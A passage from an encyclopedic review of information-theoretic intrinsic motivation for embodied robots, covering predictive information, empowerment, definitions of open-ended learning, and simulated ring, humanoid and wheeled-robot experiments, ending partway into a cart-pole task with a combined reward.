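# Information-driven intrinsic motivation for open-ended learning in embodied agents

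## What an information-based drive is

In robotics and machine learning, intrinsic motivation means a drive that comes from an agent's own experience rather than from an assigned task. In an information-driven version, a formula from information theory scores the agent's recorded sensor readings and actions, and a learning algorithm changes its behaviour to raise the score. The agent may be a real robot or a simulated body in a physics program. The formula contains no term for walking, grasping or reaching a target. According to *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019), Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first computational version of intrinsic motivation in 1991. Most of the information-theoretic drives for embodied agents followed from the 2000s onwards.

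Information-based drives are appealing partly because task scores are hard to write. An engineer who wants a dishwashing robot has to decide how much a clean plate is worth against a broken glass or a noisy motor. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) use this example in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* to show that such weights are arbitrary and fit poorly once the robot moves to a student canteen without delicate glassware.

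In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) ask whether a drive without a task can support the open-ended learning of complex behaviours in agents with bodies. They hope that an agent following such a drive will discover the regularities that its body and surroundings allow, and that any later task can exploit them. These are two separate claims, because a drive might well produce structured movement, such as a gait, that is of no use for a task nobody had in mind at the time.

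### The sensorimotor loop

A robot's actions change the world, which changes what the robot senses next. Zahedi and colleagues draw this cycle, the sensorimotor loop, as a causal graph with four kinds of variables: the state of the world (*W*), the sensor readings (*S*), the state of the controller, which is the robot's "brain" and might be a neural network (*C*), and the signals sent to the motors (*A*). Arrows run from *W* to *S*, *S* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. The next state of the world depends on *A* and the previous *W*.

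The world in this graph includes the robot's own body. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) justifies this choice on the grounds that the controller has access only to the closed loop of signals, which does not distinguish a worn knee joint from a slippery floor. The action variable covers only the command the robot sends, not its effect on the body. As *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) points out, a robot has access to that command, but its motors are noisy and it never observes the command's final effect directly.

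For an agent without memory the loop reduces to three conditional probabilities, which *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) sets out. The sensor distribution β(*s*|*w*) gives the chance of a reading in a given state of the world. The policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the chance of an action after a given reading, and α(*w′*|*w*,*a*) gives the chance of the next world state. Chaining them yields the only thing the agent can observe about its own influence:

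$$p(s'|s,a)=\sum_{w,w'} p(w|s)\,\alpha(w'|w,a)\,\beta(s'|w')$$

Here *p*(*w*|*s*) is the probability that the world is in state *w* when the sensors read *s*. Different world states can produce the same reading, so a deterministic world may look random to the agent. Better sensors would change the statistics the agent observes, and therefore any drive computed from them, even if the world stayed the same.

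Zahedi and colleagues also use the graph to distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. An extrinsic reward serves a particular task and may use any variable, including *W*. An example is the distance a robot covers across the floor, measured by an outside observer. An intrinsic reward may use only *S*, *A* and *C*, and it must not depend on a task. Both conditions are necessary. Some simulated robots have sensors that report the complete state of the world, so restricting the reward to *S*, *A* and *C* excludes nothing, as Zahedi and colleagues concede about one of their own test systems.

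A robot can sense its battery charge, so a reward for a full battery would meet the first condition. But Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, exclude it because it depends on what the sensor channel represents. On their account, an intrinsic measure uses only the mathematical structure of the values, whether they come from a thermometer or a camera. This rules out a reward for finding food but allows one for surprise.

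Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead call a reward extrinsic if it is a fixed function of state and action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. Taken literally, this criterion would make empowerment extrinsic, although they list it among their intrinsic examples. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choices can carry into its future sensor states. It is a property of the situation and the available actions, and Belikov (2026) stresses in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that it is not a property of the policy. The rule based on the loop avoids this problem by defining an intrinsic reward as a task-independent score computed only from the agent's own signals.

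### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each time step *t* the agent receives a number *r*<sub>t</sub>, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the expected sum of these numbers over time,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. An agent can thus accept a poor score now for a better one later. The method does not depend on where *r*<sub>t</sub> comes from, so researchers can supply a task score, an intrinsic score or a weighted sum of the two.

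The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it senses. In a small grid world it can be a table of probabilities. In a robot it is often a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's weights. If the reward is a fixed function of state and action, the best policy settles on one action for each state. Moreno-Bote and colleagues consider this the main weakness of task rewards as an account of animal behavior. A reward for variety can keep the best policy random.

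A forward model is a learned estimate of *p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*), the probability of the next sensor state given the current one and the action. An agent can use it to compare actions before trying them, or to measure how far an outcome differed from the prediction. Computing some drives also requires the distribution of next states when the action is unknown, which is hard to learn. In a grid world with four moves, for example, an agent in the central cell can move to any of four others, and a simple predictor that outputs a single bell curve will centre it between them. Belikov describes avoiding this problem with an inverse model, which predicts the action from two successive states. This is easy in the grid world because only one move connects two neighbouring cells.

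### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. For a variable *X* that takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*),

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Y* is known:

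$$H(X|Y)=H(X,Y)-H(Y)$$

The reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X|Y)$$

Mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when the variables *X* and *Y* are independent, and stays the same if they are swapped.

Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and picks each half the time. A sensor reports which action it took and is correct 90% of the time. Before the report, the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. After it, one possibility has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

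$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469\text{ bits}$$

The mutual information between action and sensor is therefore 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits.

A sensor that is right half the time carries no information. One that is always wrong carries the full bit, since the agent need only reverse the report, so mutual information does not depend on what the signals mean, as Oudeyer and Kaplan require. It does depend on the agent's habits. If the agent goes left nine times out of ten, the 90% sensor yields only about 0.21 bits, because there was less uncertainty to remove. This sensor carries the most information when the agent goes left and right equally often.

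A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so their measured entropy depends on the resolution of the measurement. A finer resolution distinguishes more outcomes and gives a higher entropy. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (Martius and Olbrich, 2015) shows that, as the resolution improves, the mutual information between successive states approaches a finite value in a noisy system but grows without limit in a deterministic one. A value in bits for a robot therefore means little unless the resolution is also reported.

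### Where the term comes from

Psychologists needed the idea because mid-twentieth-century theories explained some behaviour badly. Behaviourists explained action by rewards such as food and drives such as hunger. Baldassarre recalls two findings that did not fit this account. Harry Harlow found in 1950 that animals engage with puzzles spontaneously, and a 1955 study found that they will learn a response that does nothing but turn on a light. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, wrote that the literature had almost ignored exploration until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of its strength challenged the dominant theories of motivation. Some psychologists tried to repair those theories by adding a drive to explore or to manipulate. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not work like hunger, since it does not restore the body to balance.

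Daniel Berlyne's account is the closest to the drives used in robots. In a 1965 text quoted by Oudeyer and Kaplan, he called novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity "collative" properties because each depends on comparing new information with earlier information or with what the organism expected. He added that they could all be described using information theory.

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), Richard Ryan and Edward Deci instead defined intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction" rather than for some separable outcome. "Intrinsic" in this sense is narrower than "internal". A child who does homework to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, but an extrinsic one. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer Berlyne's account for machines because a definition based on separable outcomes can become circular. Another advantage of Berlyne's account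 is that an engineer can write down a comparison between signals, while it is less clear how to do this for satisfaction.

### What "open-ended" and "complex" have meant

In robotics, open-ended learning often refers to a way of training a robot. Baldassarre describes long periods in which the agent, like a young child, acquires knowledge and skills on its own that may later help it with a user's tasks. He proposes measuring success in two phases. In the REAL competition, a simulated arm with a camera and gripper first plays with objects and receives no goal or reward. The organisers then ask it to recreate particular arrangements of those objects. This directly tests whether the learning was useful, but no finite set of test tasks can show that the learning would have continued.

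In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) isolate one property of open-ended learning, the continual production of novelty. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any moment, it will later produce something new to that observer. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things. The definition admits trivial cases, as they acknowledge, such as a system that sets itself the goals of counting to 1, to 2, to 3 and so on. A stricter observer can reject counting as not interestingly new, but then whether a process is open-ended depends largely on the observer's taste.

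Novelty alone is also easy to achieve, because noise is always new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) therefore add learnability as a second condition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They define both conditions relative to an observer who uses a statistical model to predict what the system will produce. The output is novel if, whenever the model is frozen, there is always later output that it predicts less well. It is learnable if a longer history always lowers the model's expected error. Uniform static on a television stops being novel once the observer has learned its distribution. If someone keeps switching the static to arbitrary new distributions, it is not learnable, because the earlier distributions don't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness over a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent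 trained on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, whose behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training.

Even novel and learnable output need not make an agent better at anything, and this is the objection of Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They measure useful information by what they call the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ,

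$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and *r̄*<sub>θ</sub>(*A*) for the average reward of action *A*. In words, *B*<sub>ρ</sub> is the least information about the environment that a choice of action must contain to earn ρ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. A row of ten slot machines can never qualify, however large the payouts, because picking out one machine takes at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment with infinitely many adjustable components that does.

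This is the most exact of the definitions and so far the least applicable to robots. It covers only bandits, problems in which an action brings a reward but does not change the world, whereas an embodied agent changes its world with every step. It also assumes a reward, and an agent with only an intrinsic drive receives none in the relevant sense until somebody sets it test tasks, as in Baldassarre's second phase.

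Martius and Olbrich give "complex" a more technical meaning. They start from excess entropy, which for a long, statistically steady recording equals the information that the past contains about the future. It is zero for a motionless robot, because there is nothing to predict, and also for pure noise, which is unpredictable. To handle the effect of resolution, they separate the dimension of a movement (roughly, how many independent numbers describe it) from a remainder, core complexity, which ideally does not change with resolution. They analysed a simulated six-legged robot whose learning they had stopped after two, four and eight minutes, by which time it had progressed from bobbing up and down to whole-body jumping. Core complexity at coarse scales rose from 0.85 to 3.9 to 4.8 nats. A standard estimator of mutual information, at the finest scale, gave roughly 9, 5.5 and 4 nats and so ranked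 the three behaviours in reverse, because noise in the movement had increased with learning.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) uses a simpler measure, scoring wheeled robots by how quickly their wheel speeds change on average, but notes that the method is not general. Excess entropy has a different weakness. It is almost the same quantity as predictive information, one of the drives under examination, so an agent trained on that drive should score well on it more or less by construction.

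The main drives attach their scores to different parts of the loop:

| Drive | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Predictive information | Sensor readings that vary widely yet follow predictably from earlier ones |
| Empowerment | Situations where the agent's choices can make a large and reliable difference to what it senses later |
| Skill discovery | A set of behaviours distinct enough for a trained network to tell them apart by the states they visit |
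| Information gain | Observations that change the agent's model of how the world works |
| Maximum occupancy | Long-run variety in the agent's sequences of actions and states |

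## Predictive information in a simulated ring robot and a humanoid

A robot that thrashes about at random has a varied stream of sensor readings, and one that stands still has a predictable stream. Predictive information is high only when the stream is both. It is the mutual information between the past and the future of the readings,

$$I(S_{\text{past}};S_{\text{future}})=H(S_{\text{future}})-H(S_{\text{future}}|S_{\text{past}})$$

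No robot can sample its entire past and future, so most experiments use a one-step form:

$$I(S_{t+1};S_t)=H(S_{t+1})-H(S_{t+1}|S_t)$$

The first term measures variety, meaning how uncertain the next reading is to an observer who knows only how often each reading occurs. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the current reading. It is small when the robot's actions have predictable consequences.

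Three hypothetical robots each have one sensor with four possible readings. The first cycles through the readings in a fixed order. All four are equally common, so the variety is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. The current reading determines the next, so no uncertainty is subtracted and the score is 2 bits. The second robot jumps at random among the four readings. It has the same variety, but the current reading does not help predict the next, so it scores 0. The third stands still and also scores 0, because its reading never varies. If the cycling robot slips one time in ten and lands on any of the three wrong readings with equal probability, it gets an intermediate score of about 1.37 bits.

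The one-step form equals the full predictive information only if the current reading contains everything in the past that bears on the future. Suppose a sensor repeats the sequence low, low, high, high. After either reading, the next is equally likely to be low or high, so the one-step score is 0. Two consecutive readings are enough to predict everything that follows, and the full predictive information is 2 bits. Joint angles have a similar gap because a single angle does not show which way the joint is moving.

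### Wheeled robots and homeokinesis

Researchers used predictive information to describe robots' behavior before they used it to control that behavior. *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2008) measured it for a two-wheeled robot in an arena with obstacles. It peaked when the robot explored widely while remaining sensitive to its surroundings. In the same year, Der, Güttler and Ay coupled five wheeled robots into a chain and found that the predictive information of a single wheel sensor was highest when the robots cooperated and the whole chain could travel.

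Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, turned the measure into a learning rule. They simulated one, three or five coupled robots in a bare eight-by-eight-metre arena and sorted each wheel's speed into four bins. In one arrangement, each wheel had its own controller, which sensed only that wheel, so the measure could reach at most 2 bits. In the other, a single controller ran both wheels of a robot, which gave 16 possible combined readings and a maximum of 4 bits. The controllers did not communicate, and the rest of the chain affected a wheel's sensor only by dragging or pushing on that wheel.

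After a million updates, or about 27.5 simulated hours, the lone robot with separate wheel controllers reached 1.80 bits of predictive information per wheel. While the robot drove straight, each wheel alternated between a fast speed and a slightly slower one, and about one time in twenty it changed direction from the slower speed. Over a long run, each wheel therefore visited all four speed bins, but its next bin was usually predictable.

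The chains with separate wheel controllers scored only 0.80 to 0.84 bits per wheel. Yet the chain of five was the fastest to explore the arena well, followed by the chain of three, with the lone robot far behind. The chains explored faster because their coupled wheels made long runs in one direction. In the chain of three, a wheel at full speed kept its direction only about 60% of the time, but the chain reversed only if about four wheels switched together. Zahedi, Ay and Der put the chance of this at roughly 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or 2.6%. A higher score therefore does not mean better exploration when the bodies differ.

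The lone robot's shared controller stopped at a poor local maximum when it learned from scratch, although its table had only 256 entries. A shared controller can reproduce anything that two separate controllers do, so it should score at least as well per robot, but this one reached only 1.66 of its 4 bits. When the researchers assembled a shared controller from two trained wheel controllers, it kept their better behaviour through another million updates.

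Homeokinesis, a principle Ralf Der proposed in 2001, led to much the same rule. It balances instability in a robot's movement, which keeps the robot active, against predictability, which keeps the activity from becoming chaotic. Zahedi, Ay and Der point out that maximising predictive information gives the homeokinetic learning rule if the robot's model of the world is a deterministic function with Gaussian noise added.

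*Information-driven self-organization* (2011) analyzed linear systems. The drive made the controller of a noisy oscillator sweep through the available frequencies. If the world contained a hidden oscillation, the controller came to resonate with it. This suggested that the drive could find movements that suit a particular body. But a linear system has no built-in limit, and the drive eventually makes its movements grow without bound.

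### A measure for a robot that keeps changing

A table of probabilities is workable for wheels with four speed bins, but a robot with 18 joints and four bins per joint would have 4<sup>18</sup>, or about 69 billion, sensor states. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) replaces the table with equations for continuous signals and also addresses a problem in the definition of predictive information.

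Computing entropy requires a distribution of sensor readings. An observer can estimate one from a long recording if the robot's behavior stays the same throughout, but a developing robot's behavior changes. If it crawls for a minute and then rocks on its back for a minute, the pooled statistics describe neither movement, and the robot's behavior will have changed again by the time it has learned from them.

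Their solution is to fix a recent starting point. Let τ be a small number of time steps. The time-local predictive information is

$$I^{\tau}=I(S_t;S_{t-1}\,|\,S_{t-\tau}=s_{t-\tau})$$

where *s*<sub>t−τ</sub> is the reading the robot actually had τ steps ago. Imagine restarting the robot many times from that reading. Small disturbances differ from one restart to the next, so the later readings fan out. The formula gives the mutual information between the last two readings across all these imagined restarts.

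The robot does not have to carry them out, because it can use a forward model. Combining the model with the controller gives a function ψ that predicts the next reading from the current one, so that

$$s_t=\psi(s_{t-1})+\xi_t$$

where ξ<sub>t</sub> is the prediction error, treated as noise. Now let δ*s*<sub>t</sub> be the gap between the actual reading and the one predicted from the start of the window. For small errors, this gap evolves as

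$$\delta s_t\approx L\,\delta s_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

The matrix *L* contains the slopes of ψ. Each entry gives the change in one sensor at the next step when another sensor is nudged slightly now. If the errors are also Gaussian, the time-local predictive information reduces to a difference between two determinants:

$$I^{\tau}=\tfrac12\ln|\Sigma|-\tfrac12\ln|D|$$

Here *D* is the covariance matrix of the one-step errors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gaps accumulated over the window. A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of points, and its determinant is proportional to the square of the cloud's volume. The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the volume of the cloud of possible readings and the volume that single-step noise alone would produce.

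With a window of one step the two clouds are identical and the score is zero. Two steps are the shortest useful window, and give

$$\Sigma=D+LDL^{\top}$$

Martius and colleagues used this window in their robot experiments. Their humanoid simulation updated 50 times a second, so the two-step window lasted 40 milliseconds. Movements lasting many seconds are therefore a by-product of the rule, which doesn't score behavior over periods that long.

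### The update rule

The controller is a single layer of neurons, one for each motor. It computes

$$a=\tanh(Cs+h)$$

where *C* is now a matrix of connection weights, *h* is a list of biases, and the tanh function keeps every motor command between −1 and 1. The forward model is linear. It adapts quickly, so that a crude model can remain accurate for whatever the robot happens to be doing.

At every time step the algorithm moves *C* and *h* a little way up the slope of ln|Σ|, with a step size ε called the update rate. It estimates this slope from the single latest set of readings instead of averaging over many. For the two-step window the rule is

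$$\frac{\Delta C_{ij}}{\varepsilon}=\delta\mu_i\,\delta s_j-\gamma_i a_i s_j,\qquad \frac{\Delta h_i}{\varepsilon}=-\gamma_i a_i$$

In the first product, δ*s*<sub>j</sub> is the previous deviation at sensor *j*. The factor δμ<sub>i</sub> is the latest deviation, traced back through the forward model to motor *i*. The factor γ<sub>i</sub> is a learning rate for each neuron and is normally positive.

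The first product is Hebbian, meaning that it strengthens the connection from a sensor to a motor when their deviations occur together, so the next similar disturbance has a larger effect. On its own, it would drive the neurons to the flat ends of the tanh curve, where a motor command is at its extreme and hardly responds to the sensors. The second product is anti-Hebbian, because it weakens a connection when input and output are both strong. Together, the two terms push each motor neuron towards the steep middle of its curve, where it responds most to the sensors.

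This update follows only half of the formula, because Martius and colleagues leave out ln|*D*| on the assumption that the noise does not depend on the controller. The rule therefore increases the amplification of small disturbances regardless of whether a movement is hard to predict. They defend the assumption by arguing that such simple controllers typically generate predictable behaviour. That may well be true of their robots, but the predictability then comes from the design of the controller and the body rather than from the drive.

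### Why a single neuron never settles

The smallest example has one sensor, one neuron and one motor, and the sensor reads back the last command with a little noise:

$$s_t=\tanh(Cs_{t-1}+h)+\xi_t$$

All the matrices are now single numbers. If the noise has variance *D*, the two-step variance is *D*(1 + *L*²). The noise cancels from the ratio of the two, leaving

$$I^{\tau}=\tfrac12\ln(1+L^2)$$

The slope is *L* = *C*(1 − *a*²), where *a* is the neuron's output. It is greatest when the output is zero.

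With *C* held at 1.2 and *h* starting at 0, the neuron has two resting outputs, at about +0.66 and −0.66. The slope at either is 0.68, which gives a score of 0.19 nats. The score would be highest at an output of zero, at 0.45 nats, but the neuron cannot rest there because the slope would be 1.2, and a slope above 1 makes every small deviation grow.

Suppose it is resting at the positive output. The rule for *h* subtracts a multiple of the output at each step, so *h* falls, the output slides towards the steeper part of the curve, and the score rises. When *h* reaches about −0.056 the slope is exactly 1 and the score is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. The positive resting point then disappears. The neuron drops to the negative one, now at about −0.73, and its score falls to 0.13 nats. Since the output is now negative, the same rule raises *h* until the neuron jumps back. (These values assume that *h*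 changes slowly.)

Martius and colleagues call this a self-induced hysteresis oscillation. Hysteresis means that the state depends on its history, so at *h* = 0 the output may be positive or negative, depending on which side the neuron came from. When they let *C* adapt as well, it rose to about 1.2 and stayed near that value while the oscillation continued. Homeokinesis gives the same equations in this one-dimensional case, apart from the speed of the changes.

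The neuron keeps moving because the window is short. Over a window long enough to contain many noise-driven jumps between the two resting points, the score would be highest when both were equally stable, at *h* = 0, and learning would converge there. A two-step window covers only the neuron's current resting point, and following the score makes that point less stable. The oscillation continues even as the noise shrinks to zero, so the variety does not depend on a random number generator. This matters to Martius and colleagues because they regard an agent as autonomous only if its actions vary according to its own internal laws.

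### The ring robot

The ARMBAND is a simulated ring with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. Each joint has its own one-neuron controller, which receives the joint's measured position and sets a target for its motor. As in the wheeled chain, the controllers interact only through the body. Martius and colleagues made the motors weak so that the ring sags under gravity. With strong motors, it would stay nearly circular and a slight push would make it roll.

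With the weights fixed and the biases at zero, no setting produced substantial locomotion. The researchers then let the biases adapt and measured how far the ring travelled on an empty plane in ten simulated minutes, with ten runs for each update rate. The ring stayed more or less in place below a threshold rate but travelled at a wide range of rates above it. Each neuron tends to oscillate like the single neuron above, but the position it senses also depends on the other 17 joints and the ground. These influences coordinate the separate oscillations into a rolling movement.

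The ring climbed over an obstacle and reversed when it hit a wall. Martius and colleagues argue that the reversal was not a simple bounce, because it occurred mainly when the motors were weak and involved changes in the biases. The robot stopped when they set the update rate to zero during a run and started again when they restored the rate.

An earlier project by Christian Rempis used artificial evolution to make the ARMBAND roll in a chosen direction, which took many generations and a fitness score written for the purpose. The information-driven version rolled almost at once, but it went left or right by chance in each run, and the drive provides no way to specify a direction.

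These experiments show that continual adaptation makes the ring move, but they are weaker evidence that predictive information is responsible, because the comparison was with frozen controllers, which cannot oscillate in the same way. A ring whose 18 biases followed some other rhythm that reacted to joint positions might also roll. Testing such a ring would have separated the effect of the information measure from that of oscillation in general.

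### The humanoid

A single controller drives all 17 of the humanoid's joints, taking the 17 measured angles as input and producing 17 target angles as output. It has 289 connection weights and 17 biases. The robot has no sensors besides those for its joint angles, so it receives no direct signal about whether it is upright or touching the ground.

Martius and colleagues placed the humanoid in four settings: on flat ground, hanging from a bungee-like spring, with its hands attached to a high bar, and in a narrow pit. It ran for 40 simulated minutes in each, from three starting poses that differed by at most 5 degrees. All 12 runs began with the same controller, which the researchers had prepared in the bungee setting, and none had added noise. Martius and colleagues describe the humanoid's behavior on flat ground as smooth patterns that repeat several times and then vanish as new ones replace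 them.

The researchers recorded the weight matrix *C* every second and grouped the runs by how similar their matrices were on average. The three runs in each setting fell into the same group. The pit runs were the most distinct, which is plausible because the walls restrict the joints most, and the high-bar runs came next. The ground and bungee matrices were much more alike, although the movements looked quite different.

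This shows that the surroundings change the controller even though it senses only joint angles. The three starts in each of the four settings were almost identical, so the results provide little evidence about other settings. No robot was moved from one setting to another, so it is unknown how long the change lasts.

A second analysis measured how many independent movements the robot was making. The researchers cut the joint recordings from the bungee setting into chunks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of joints that account for most of the variation. They defined the effective dimension as the number of combinations needed to cover 95% of the variance. This dimension is 1 when all the joints move in proportion in a rigid rhythm, and nearly 17 when 17 joints move independently.

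The dimension was low in short chunks and rose as the chunks became longer. Ten-second chunks close together in time involved similar movements, while distant ones usually did not, although some earlier movements returned later. The robot thus appears to pass through a series of coordinated patterns, each using a few combinations of joints, which would explain the rise. Frozen controllers produced less complex behaviour on this measure.

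### Measuring the complexity of such behaviour

Principal component analysis captures only linear relations between joints, and a high dimension is easy to obtain, since random motor commands had the highest of all. Martius and Olbrich developed their measure of core complexity partly for these reasons. Besides the jumping hexapod, they analysed a simulated snake with eight segments and 14 controlled joint angles, driven by a simplified rule related to the 2013 one. The snake soon settled into rolling sideways or crawling, and continued until something disturbed it.

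At coarse resolution, both movements had a dimension of about 1, because they could be described almost fully by one number, the phase of the cycle. At fine resolution, the dimension of crawling rose to about 2.5. Crawling had a core complexity of 0.94 nats, compared with 0.69 for rolling, whereas the uncorrected excess entropy would have ranked rolling higher. The margins of error are 0.16 and 0.14 nats respectively, so the two ranges overlap and the ranking is suggestive at best.

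Their mathematics also reveals a tension in the drive. For a deterministic movement of dimension *D* (here a number, not the noise matrix), the predictive information at resolution ε (here the size of the smallest distinguishable difference) grows as

$$\text{const}-D\ln\varepsilon$$

If the sensors distinguish differences of one hundredth, each extra dimension adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is several times the core complexity of the snake's crawling. A robot that fully maximised predictive information would therefore mainly try to use as many independent movements as it could. Martius and Olbrich note that walking and most other familiar movements instead tie many joints to a single rhythm. The coordinated patterns of 2013 seem to depend on maximising predictive information only locally and approximately.

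Martius and colleagues expected the drive to keep a robot between order and chaos. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, tested a related idea in the Ising model, a grid of magnetic sites that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They treated each site as an agent that senses its local energy and either flips or stays. As the strength of alignment rises past a critical value, the grid passes from disorder to order. Predictive information peaked close to this point under one standard flipping rule, but under another it peaked as the alignment strength approached zero, where the grid as a whole is disordered.

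The difference comes from how a site behaves when alignment hardly matters. Under the first rule, it flips with probability one half, so its next reading is unpredictable. Under the second, it flips whenever its turn comes, which reverses its energy reading, so its future is easy to predict however disordered the grid looks. A magnetic site is very different from a robot, and the model was at equilibrium, but the result shows that high predictive information for each part does not guarantee order in the whole.

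### The curse of dimensionality

The number of poses a body can take grows exponentially with its number of joints, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With ten positions per joint, a 17-joint robot has 10<sup>17</sup> poses, whereas 40 minutes at 50 updates a second gives only 120,000 readings. Martius and colleagues argue that their method is a promising way around this problem, because the body's responses steer the search towards a small set of physically meaningful movements.

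The claim holds up well as far as computation goes. The algorithm never has to fill in a table of sensor states. Its most computationally intensive step, calculating the inverse of Σ, takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of sensors. The experiments also show that one update rule can produce coordinated movement in bodies with 17 or 18 joints without being tuned to a task.

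It is much less certain that the search itself escapes the curse of dimensionality. The two robots have about the same number of joints, so the experiments do not show how the time needed to find new patterns grows with that number. Low dimension in a short chunk is also weak evidence, because any smooth rhythmic movement would have it. A search can always be made small by leaving out most of the space, and the 2013 experiments set no task that could show whether this one leaves out anything valuable.

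Martius and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk. Because the search depends entirely on what the robot is currently doing, it might become too narrow. They don't see this as a problem for active movements, which the rule keeps destabilising, but say the search may be too restrictive for behaviours that require stability. For a humanoid, standing on two legs would be an example.

### What the robot retains

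Martius and colleagues call what their rule does "exploration dynamics" rather than learning, "since actually nothing is learnt". The weights never converge on a finished behaviour. The forward model does learn in the ordinary sense, since it reduces its prediction error, but it adapts so fast that it mostly reflects recent movement. The grouping of the humanoid runs shows that the controller carries traces of its current surroundings. Neither component stores past behaviours that the robot could return to at will.

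How much of a behaviour the weights store at a given moment depends on the robot. The ARMBAND stopped rolling when the updates stopped, so its rolling came only from the continuing interaction between the changing biases and the body. Martius and Olbrich's hexapod, which used the simplified rule, kept jumping after they froze its controller. Its fixed weights did store the behaviour, but only because the researchers chose when to stop the updates and save the weights.

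The method's practical value therefore depends on combining it with other learning. Martius and colleagues suggest that a second level of learning could assemble the patterns into more complex behaviour, or that the drive could replace random exploration in reinforcement learning and presumably make learning much faster. They tested neither idea in these experiments. Zahedi and colleagues took up the second idea later in 2013 by adding one-step predictive information to a task reward.

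## Predictive information combined with a task reward

Zahedi and colleagues combined predictive information with a task reward in a weighted sum, to see whether a robot would then learn the task faster. At the end of each trial run, or episode, the learning algorithm received a single score:

$$R=R_{\text{ex}}+\lambda\,R_{\max}\,R_{\text{in}}$$

Here *R*<sub>ex</sub> is the extrinsic reward for the episode, *R*<sub>max</sub> is its maximum possible value, and *R*<sub>in</sub> is the intrinsic reward, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. With a weight λ of 1%, a perfect intrinsic score is worth 1% of a perfect task score. The weight stayed constant throughout training. In separate runs, Zahedi and colleagues replaced predictive information with the entropy of the sensor readings, which rewards variety regardless of predictability.

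### How the robot searched for a policy

Each policy was a neural network with a fixed structure, so learning meant finding good values for its connection weights and biases, μ. Many reinforcement learning methods explore by adding noise to every action. Parameter-based exploration instead adds noise to the network, once per episode. The algorithm draws a list of random numbers ε, runs one episode with the parameters μ + ε and another with μ − ε, and compares their scores *r*<sup>+</sup> and *r*<sup>−</sup>. It then changes each parameter by

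$$\Delta\mu_i=\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_i\,(r^+-r^-)}{2m-r^+-r^-}$$

where α is the learning rate and *m* is the highest score so far. If adding ε gave the better score, μ moves towards μ + ε. Otherwise it moves the other way. A second equation adjusts how large the random changes to each parameter should be.

The method needs only one number per episode, so the algorithm can compute the predictive information afterwards from the recorded readings. The formula also suggests how an intrinsic reward might help in a hard task, where most early episodes earn nothing. If both episodes earn the same score, μ does not change, but predictive information can still differ between two failed episodes and so give the search a direction.

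Computing it for a whole six-legged robot is impractical, because an episode of about 1,000 steps is far too short to fill a table of all the combined readings of 12 joint sensors. Zahedi and colleagues therefore picked two sensors *k* and *l* at random and computed

$$I\big(S_k(t+1),S_l(t+1);\,S_k(t),S_l(t)\big)$$

They summed the results for 20 of the 66 available pairs, having found that more pairs made no difference. The estimate needs no model of the body. It can detect coordination between two joints but not patterns that exist only across three or more.

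### The weighted sum in three tasks

In the first task, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it by moving back and forth along a track. At each step the cart earned 2 minus its distance from the centre of the track if the pole was within 5 degrees of upright, and nothing otherwise. Zahedi and colleagues chose this task partly because success conflicts with the intrinsic reward. A balanced pole hardly moves, so its angle has low entropy. They tried weights from 0 to 5% for the intrinsic reward, with 100 runs at each weight. Even at 5%, a perfect intrinsic score was worth only as much as one second of perfect balancing in a 20-second episode.

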